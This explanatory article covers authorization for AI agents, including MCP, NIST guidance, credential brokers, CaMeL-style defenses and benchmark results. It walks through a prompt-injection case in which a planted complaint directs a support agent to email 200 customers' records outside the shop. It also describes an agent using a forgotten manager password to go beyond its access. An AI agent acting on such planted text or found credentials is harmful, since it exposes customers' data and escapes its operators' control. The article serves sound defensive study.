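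MCP also has a rule against one form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who lacks that authority. Some MCP servers connect their clients to an outside service and use the same identity there for all of them. Once Daniel has approved such a server at the service, an attacker who registers a new client with the server might get a token without further approval from him. The server must therefore ask for Daniel's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding the request to the service.

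The Model Context Protocol blog also lists a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets a company decide centrally which servers its employees' software may connect to. Employees then get those connections at their first login instead of approving each one. This should also make access easier to withdraw, since the company can change it in one place.

MCP's standard token is still a bearer token. In March, the OpenID group wrote that work on proof of possession and workload identities for MCP was in draft, and urged that it be finished. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for coming versions.

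### What NIST has asked and advised

NIST is still deciding what to recommend for agents. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper, open for comment until April 2, that proposed a laboratory project to apply existing identity standards, including MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, to agents. The project would begin with agents inside organisations, such as those that manage calendars, respond to security alerts or write and deploy software, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

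Booth and colleagues also asked reviewers several questions, including whether access rules can change automatically when an agent gains a new tool and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. For example, an employee might be allowed to see a list of departments, a list of job titles and the total salary bill for each department. If one department has a single member, an agent that combines this information can work out that person's salary, even though each access was allowed.

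The NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the project, has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now calls the programs "SI agents", for "super intelligence".

NIST's post *Back to the Future* draws on some of the comments and names five poor practices. The first is sharing a person's credentials with an agent, as Daniel did. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over the agent a customer uses and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

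The second is giving agents long-lived keys. Companies sometimes have little choice. The OpenID Foundation group reported in March that most AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a fixed key for direct access to their models. A company that wants to keep that key away from its agents has to send their requests through a gateway that holds the key.

The third problem is overly broad access. A support worker with permission to delete the whole order database will probably never think to use it, but an agent trying to clear a backlog might. Narrow permissions are not enough, because agents may exploit flaws or find forgotten credentials that give them more access. The company therefore also has to remove old passwords and keys from systems the agent was never supposed to use.

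The fourth practice is running an agent under a person's account on that person's computer. Programmers like this because the agent can work directly with their files. But the agent can open anything the programmer can, and the company has no central list of such agents. NIST suggests confining the agent to a sandbox on that computer.

### Why a person cannot approve everything

The last practice on NIST's list is relying too heavily on human approval. Asking a person before each step fails because people cannot keep up, even though it looks like the safest form of complete mediation, since somebody with authority checks every access. If an agent makes ten requests a second and Daniel needs five seconds to read each one, he needs 25 hours to approve half an hour of the agent's work.

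In practice Daniel would stop reading the approval requests. NIST compares this to attacks in which an intruder with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can train people to approve requests for the same reason, even when there is no attacker. The log would still show that Daniel approved each step, so it would look like better evidence of his consent than it is.

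The OpenID Foundation group recommends that people set rules in advance and that the authorization system enforce them. Daniel's manager might decide that the agent may refund up to $50 on an order with a photograph of the damage, and must pause for anything larger. If six of 300 refunds exceed $50, Daniel reviews only those six and can spend a few minutes on each. The rule has to be in the gateway or the refund service, because the agent may ignore a rule that is only in its instructions.

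NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions before the agent starts. This suits tasks whose steps are fairly predictable, but an agent that needs another tool partway through has to get a new approval.

The July version of MCP lets a tool pause mid-call while the server requests input, such as a confirmation or a missing detail. The client then sends the original request again with the answer attached. A refund tool could use this for the six large refunds. A malicious server could also use it to ask Daniel for his password, and NIST notes the protocol's warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

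### A broker that holds the credentials

Some researchers have designed systems in which the agent never holds a credential that can change anything. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one built for agents that manage cloud computers. In the paper's example, an agent sends an admission service a proposal to open a new service's network port to one range of internal addresses. The admission service compares the proposal with company policy and signs a certificate for that exact change.

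The agent sends the certificate to the broker, the only component in the agent's path that can make changes. The broker checks that the signature is genuine, that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate has not expired. It also checks that the company's policy has not changed version since the admission service approved the change, that nobody has revoked the approval, and that nobody has used the certificate before. Finally, it examines the target again and refuses the change if another program has shut down that part of the network since the approval.

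Finally, the broker checks whether the cloud platform can limit a credential to the requested change. Some platforms can restrict a credential to one resource but not to one port number. On those platforms, a request to change a single port has to go through a proxy that reads its details, and the broker refuses the request if no such proxy exists. If every check passes, the broker obtains a short-lived credential for that one change, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

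This design follows the fourth and fifth requirements of 1975 unusually closely. The certificate stores an earlier decision, and the broker checks that the decision still holds just before acting on it. To revoke approvals, the company raises a central counter, and the broker rejects every certificate with an older value. The broker reads the counter every five seconds. In tests, revocation took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. If the broker can't reach the counter, it starts refusing all requests within about five seconds.

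However, all certificates share the counter, so using it to stop one agent also cancels every other agent's pending approvals, and those agents have to apply again.

He and Yu measured the delay in 5,000 trials of each kind of change. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, a change took 12.5 milliseconds without the broker, which added a median of 28.2. A firewall change on Amazon's cloud took 85 milliseconds, and the broker added 136.9, mostly to re-examine the target and obtain the credential. An agent that waited for each change to finish could therefore make about 24 changes a second on Kubernetes and four or five on Amazon's cloud. That is ample for firewall rules, which seldom change, but He and Yu accept that it is too slow for systems that adjust themselves thousands of times a second. The figures exclude the time the admission service takes to evaluate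 the proposal.

He and Yu also tested the broker against nine kinds of attack and fault, including reused certificates, requests that did not match their certificates and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker blocked all 1,000 cases of each. They built the system, chose the attacks and simulated the network failures, so the result shows only that the checks work as designed. An outside team trying to get around the broker would be a harder test.

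Re-examining the target can also block harmless changes. When the broker was set to allow no differences, it refused a change if anyone had edited even a description or label on the target since the approval. This happened to 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload.

The guarantee assumes that no agent has another credential that can make changes, and that the cloud platform refuses changes from everyone except the broker and the separate accounts that people use in emergencies. An old administrator's key in a configuration file would be enough to bypass the system. He and Yu also offer a proof that, under these assumptions, an agent can make only changes that match a valid certificate. The proof does not cover whether the admission service was right to approve a change.

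The broker also falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 requirement to check every access. It checks changes, but agents keep standing permission to read the information they need for their proposals, and reading is an access. This may be a reasonable compromise for a firewall. For a payroll database, where the main danger is that someone reads the salaries, it would leave out the most important check.

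### A permission that works once

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, proposed a similar arrangement for payments, which are closer to Daniel's refund. Their agent can only produce a structured payment request, including the amount, recipient and payment method. A separate program with fixed rules checks the request against the agent's mandate, current policy and any required approvals. If the request passes, the program signs a token containing a fingerprint of the request, and the payment system accepts the token only once.

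Suppose the checking program approves a $40 refund for the customer with the broken kettle, and someone then changes the account number. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the payment system rejects the request. If the agent gets no reply and resends the approved refund, the payment system rejects that too, because the token has already been used. A token that allowed any refund for five minutes would have let both requests through.

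Gong and colleagues compared three designs on 36 artificial attacks, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. An agent with direct access to the payment system carried out all 36. The second design ran its checks in the same software as the agent. It stopped the 16 attacks that involved an excessive amount, a forbidden asset, an expired mandate or a missing approval, but let through the other 20, which included changes made after the check and repeated payments. The third design used single-use tokens and stopped all 36. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate payments.

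The test used fixed attack inputs and no AI model. Gong and colleagues wrote that rates of exactly zero or 100% are to be expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or absent. The numbers therefore don't predict how often a real agent would misbehave. The comparison is most useful for showing where a check is needed. The second design had sensible rules, but the payment system didn't confirm that the payment it received was the one the rules had approved.

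They also planned for failures of the checking program. When it fails, payments stop unless the company has already decided who may approve them by hand, what evidence approvers must keep, and how staff will later reconcile the manual payments with the system's records. Without such a plan, somebody under pressure to pay customers would probably improvise a way around the checks.

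## What can per-request checks not decide about an AI agent?

A single-use permission ensures that a payment system makes exactly the payment approved under the rules. It does not show why an AI agent requested that payment, and the reason can come from a stranger.

Suppose Daniel's online shop has 50,000 customers and an AI support agent that answers their complaints. The agent has its own identity and short-lived access tokens. It is allowed to read any customer's record so it can look up orders, and to send email so it can reply. One complaint about a late parcel ends with instructions for the agent to email the records of the 200 most recent customers to an outside address, supposedly for an audit.

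This is prompt injection, in which text that an AI model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. If the model follows the instructions in the paragraph, the shop's gateway receives 202 requests.

| Request | What the gateway checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | May this agent read complaints? | Yes |
| Read a customer's record (200 times) | May this agent read customer records? | Yes, each time |
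| Send an email | May this agent send email? | Yes |

The gateway answers every request correctly, yet the details of 200 people leave the company. It checks each access against current permissions and identifies the agent making the request. The weak point is the third requirement of 1975, reliable identification of the source, because the agent sends all 202 requests but 201 of them originate with whoever wrote the complaint.

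### A compiler with two masters

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of this failure. It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output.

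One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to blame anyone, because the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the permission. Making the compiler refuse all file names in that directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file eventually contained at least fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

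Hardy argued that the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the customer, and could not express which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it, much like the tickets in the 1975 paper. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

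*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to the integrity of information flow, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions.

Daniel's agent is harder to fix than the compiler because an AI model receives his instructions and the customer's complaint as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. The compiler's programmers always knew which output was statistics and which was debugging, and only needed a way to specify this.

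### After the record is released

An access check decides whether to hand over a record, but does not control what the recipient does with it afterward. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control after release as a separate and more ambitious kind of protection, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example was a person who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems with such strings were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

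One system they mentioned, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read and labeled any file the program produced with the highest level it had encountered. In Daniel's shop, a similar rule would label everything the agent wrote after opening a customer's record as customer data, and the mail system could refuse to send it outside. This would keep the 200 records in the company, but it would also block every legitimate reply, because the agent has to look up an order before it can answer a question about it.

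Labels are also weak against aggregation, the problem Booth and colleagues raised, in which permitted pieces of information combine to reveal something the user is not allowed to see. Suppose a company withholds salary totals for departments with fewer than five people, to protect the salary in a one-person department. The monthly salaries in a department of six total $31,000 in March and $36,200 in April, after a seventh person joins and nothing else changes. An employee allowed to see both totals can work out that the newcomer earns $5,200 a month.

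Both totals passed the check, and the employee could read both, so a label that records permitted readers would let the employee read the difference too. To catch this, a system would have to consider which answers the employee already had. A person might think of this subtraction once, but an agent trying to estimate salaries could run it for every department and month. Saltzer and Schroeder knew that people could extract information from statistics this way, but left the subject out of their paper.

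### Filters and more resistant models

The most obvious defense is to detect the planted paragraph. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that better detection did not cure it. Programmers fixed it by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the database could never treat the text as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information in this way.

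Detectors do especially badly when planted text resembles normal business writing. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails. The emails came in two versions that differed only in one clause, which asserted some authority in one version. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

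Newer models resist attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against agents with no outside defense. The older GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in none. They warned that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance, and other testers who adapted their attacks had beaten every leading model they tried.

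An attacker is also more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly, and anyone can send Daniel's shop a hundred complaints. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures from tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the complaint

Another approach is to accept that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and to limit what the fooled model can change. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that it uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the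 program and makes the tool calls.

Daniel's complaint might go through CaMeL like this:

1. Daniel asks for a reply to the complaint. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the complaint, finds the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and emails it to the customer.
2. The interpreter fetches the complaint and asks the quarantined model for the order number.
3. The quarantined model returns a number. The planted paragraph may affect which number, but it cannot add a step that reads 200 records, because the program already exists.
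4. The interpreter looks up the order and tags the result with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the result keeps track of those tags.
5. Before sending the reply, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the call and the tags and then allows or refuses it.

The fixed program would not be enough without step 5. The planted text could make the quarantined model return another customer's order number, and the program would then send that customer's details to the attacker while still following its plan. A suitable policy would block the transfer because the attacker is not a permitted reader of that order. This is close to the 1975 idea of putting strings on information, but someone at the shop has to write the policy.

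Google DeepMind's researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. AgentDojo has 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, such as paying a bill described in a file. It plants instructions in the files, messages or web pages that the agent reads, then records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

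According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much text, and model providers usually charge by the amount of text processed. A company that handles customer records might well accept the higher price.

CaMeL does not try to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary, which Daniel might then act on. The CaMeL paper also shows that an attacker can learn private values indirectly, for example from whether a program stops with an error.

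### Tasks that do not follow a plan

CaMeL's score depends on how predictable the tasks are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan after learning something. It introduces a harder test with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, in which every task requires replanning. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The pages and messages the agent reads also contain helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

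None of the defenses that Li and colleagues tested worked well enough for real use. Some let too many attacks through. Those that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, blocked attacks but made the agent much less useful. A support agent would have the same problem, because nobody can know what a complaint requires before reading it. The privileged model could write a branch for each likely case, such as a late parcel or a broken kettle, but the writer of the complaint could then choose a branch by lying about what happened, as they could with human staff.

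CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database, which the first two agents correctly handled as untrusted data. Each agent followed its own rules, but the coordinator put a summary of that data into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

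Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points, or less than one for those two models. They ran all these tests without data policies, so the results cover attacks that add steps to a plan, not those that change a value such as an order number.

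CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, even though the whole program exists before the first call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates that program into a map of every path it could take and checks the map against rules about the whole run. One rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. Daniel's shop could forbid any program that reads several customers' records and then emails someone outside the shop. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

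### Taking the tool away

A blunter defense is to withdraw an agent's dangerous tools as soon as it reads something a stranger may have written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) calls this a fence and gives a computer-checked proof that it prevents leaks under stated conditions.

The proof needs a definition of a leak, which is difficult because useful agents disclose some information on purpose. If Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar by requesting one. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a hypothetical agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows planted text. A disclosure counts as a leak only if no message from the attacker could have made the hypothetical agent disclose the same information.

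By this definition, the agent leaks nothing to someone who sees the content and order of its messages, provided that the fence is in place no later than the first untrusted read, blocks every tool a planted instruction could call, and never unblocks one. The proof also assumes that a trusted planner has fixed the plan, that each planted instruction causes one call, and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys. It does not apply to an agent that chooses every step as it goes.

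In the shop, the agent would lose the email tool as soon as it opened the complaint. The 200 records would be safe, but the agent could no longer reply to the customer itself, only draft a reply for Daniel to send. Dongol notes that the comparison does not detect this loss of function, because the twin loses the tool too, and that a system that refused every call would count as perfectly secure.

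The idea behind these defenses is nearly as old as complete mediation. Narisetty and colleagues relate them to integrity rules that Biba published in 1977. Under those rules, a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorize trusted actions.

### Checking where each value came from

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent replan freely but checks where the data in each tool call came from. In one task, a user wants to buy a shirt again, and an email that the agent reads during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills. A request to buy the pills looks harmless by itself. But the system has recorded which data the agent used, so it can require the product number to come from the user's order history. It blocks the purchase and tells the agent why.

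This system, running the open model Qwen3 235B, completed 61% of tasks on AgentDyn, and no attack succeeded. Summers and colleagues compared it with nine other defenses. Six of them, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks. The other three completed many tasks but let many attacks through.

The explanation made a large difference. Compared with no defense, the share of tasks completed fell by 36.2 percentage points when the system ended the run at the first violation, and by 10.5 points when it gave a vague warning. The share rose by 6.5 points when the message named the broken rule.

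This is probably the strongest 2026 result on tasks that need replanning, but it required a lot of preparation. An AI model wrote rules for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. All the attacks used the same standard wording. When a document contained both the planted instruction and information the agent needed, the system used an AI model to judge whether the text contained instructions, so the zero result depends partly on a model's judgement. Across four benchmarks, average attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

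Nearly all these figures come from attacks that predate the defense. Narisetty and colleagues ran one small test of an attack written to get around Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. The tailored attack did no better than the standard one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%, but they cautioned that the model was weak and the attack may have been too. As of late 2026, a company can strongly protect tasks it can plan in advance. For open-ended work, protection depends on rules that somebody writes for each kind of task, and determined attackers have hardly tested it.

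### Credentials the agent finds

An agent can also exceed its authority without any planted text. For example, it may come across a forgotten password or key and use it, as NIST warns in its advice on agents.

Per-request checks cannot always determine who is making a request. Suppose Daniel's agent cannot open an archived order, finds his manager's password in an old configuration file, and logs in as the manager. The archive confirms that the manager has permission to open the order and logs the manager as the source of the request. Every later check in that session also attributes the agent's requests to the manager.

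The archive could detect the agent only by checking evidence beyond the password, such as a certificate tied to the manager's laptop or the identity of the program making the call. The agent's server could not present the laptop's certificate, but an agent running on the laptop probably could, which is a good reason to give agents separate machines or sandboxes.

### AI that decides who gets in

The problem becomes more serious when the agent helps run the access system. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that companies were starting to use AI and other software agents to manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. It was still unresolved how those agents should prove their identity to the policy engine. An agent might need only a fixed key where a person would need two proofs of identity, and an attacker who could communicate with the agent might trick it into granting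 more access. The agent could also mistake attacks for normal activity, or the reverse.

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes putting nine AI agents inside the policy decision point. A policy engine agent receives each request and consults specialist agents in identity, certificates and threats, any of which can have the request refused at once. If they all approve, the policy engine agent consults others on matters such as device condition and recent activity. It combines their scores, weighted by confidence, and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. The agents look up the company's written policies before answering, and the policy engine agent keeps reassessing the session afterwards.

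An AI policy engine is attractive because it could respond quickly. At three in the morning, it could connect an odd login with a new threat report and end the session, while a human administrator might not read either until nine. It could also give reasons for its decision, which a numerical score doesn't include.

In tests, the system made the right decision 95.0% of the time. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 staff and 14.4 million requests a day, a 5% error rate would mean 720,000 wrong decisions daily. Real requests may be easier than test cases, so the true number could be much lower. However, a fixed rule that compares a job title with a list makes no errors of this kind.

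Roy and colleagues argue that one compromised agent could at worst block access, because several agents must agree to grant it. That seems right for the specialists, but the policy engine agent chooses which specialists to consult and announces the result, so an attacker who fooled it might not need to fool the others. The agents also read material, such as activity logs, that can contain text an attacker typed. Ideally, someone can analyse a reference monitor completely, but nobody can do that for nine prompted AI models.

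It would be safer to let AI agents only restrict access. They could end a session or demand a new login, but fixed rules would have to approve every grant. An agent's mistake would then interrupt someone's work without exposing a record, although an attacker could still try to trigger enough false alarms to halt the company's work.

### How far narrow permissions help

Defenders of access checks reasonably reply that an agent can misuse only the access it has. The gateway's rules in the opening example were very loose, and tighter ones would have changed the outcome.

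| Limit on the agent | Most customers' records that one complaint could expose |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| It may email only the person who complained | 50,000 |
| It may read three records per complaint | 3 |
| It may read only the record of the customer who logged in to complain | 1, the customer's own |

The second limit stops this email, because the outside address is not the sender's. But the attacker wrote the complaint, so a slightly different paragraph could ask for the records in the reply. The third limit works for one complaint, but a hundred complaints could expose 300 records unless the shop also sets a daily limit.

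The last limit is the best, and it is essentially Hardy's solution. The customer's login gives the agent access to one record, so the agent has no general permission that a stranger could use. Even if the model follows the planted paragraph completely, the gateway will refuse all 200 reads except any of the attacker's own record. The shop must take the customer's identity from the login, not from the complaint.

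Monitoring would have been a poor substitute. At ten requests a second, the agent reads 200 records in 20 seconds, so an alert at the hundredth record leaves ten seconds to stop it.

Some jobs cannot have such narrow permissions. If Daniel asks an agent why 300 parcels were late last week, it needs all 300 orders, and an instruction planted in any of them could try to make the agent send the rest elsewhere. The permissions limit the loss to 300 records, but preventing it requires a fence or a check on where the data goes. Narrow permissions also don't protect against false information. A false complaint could lead the agent to report that the shop owes a customer $400, and Daniel, who can approve up to $500, could approve the payment himself.
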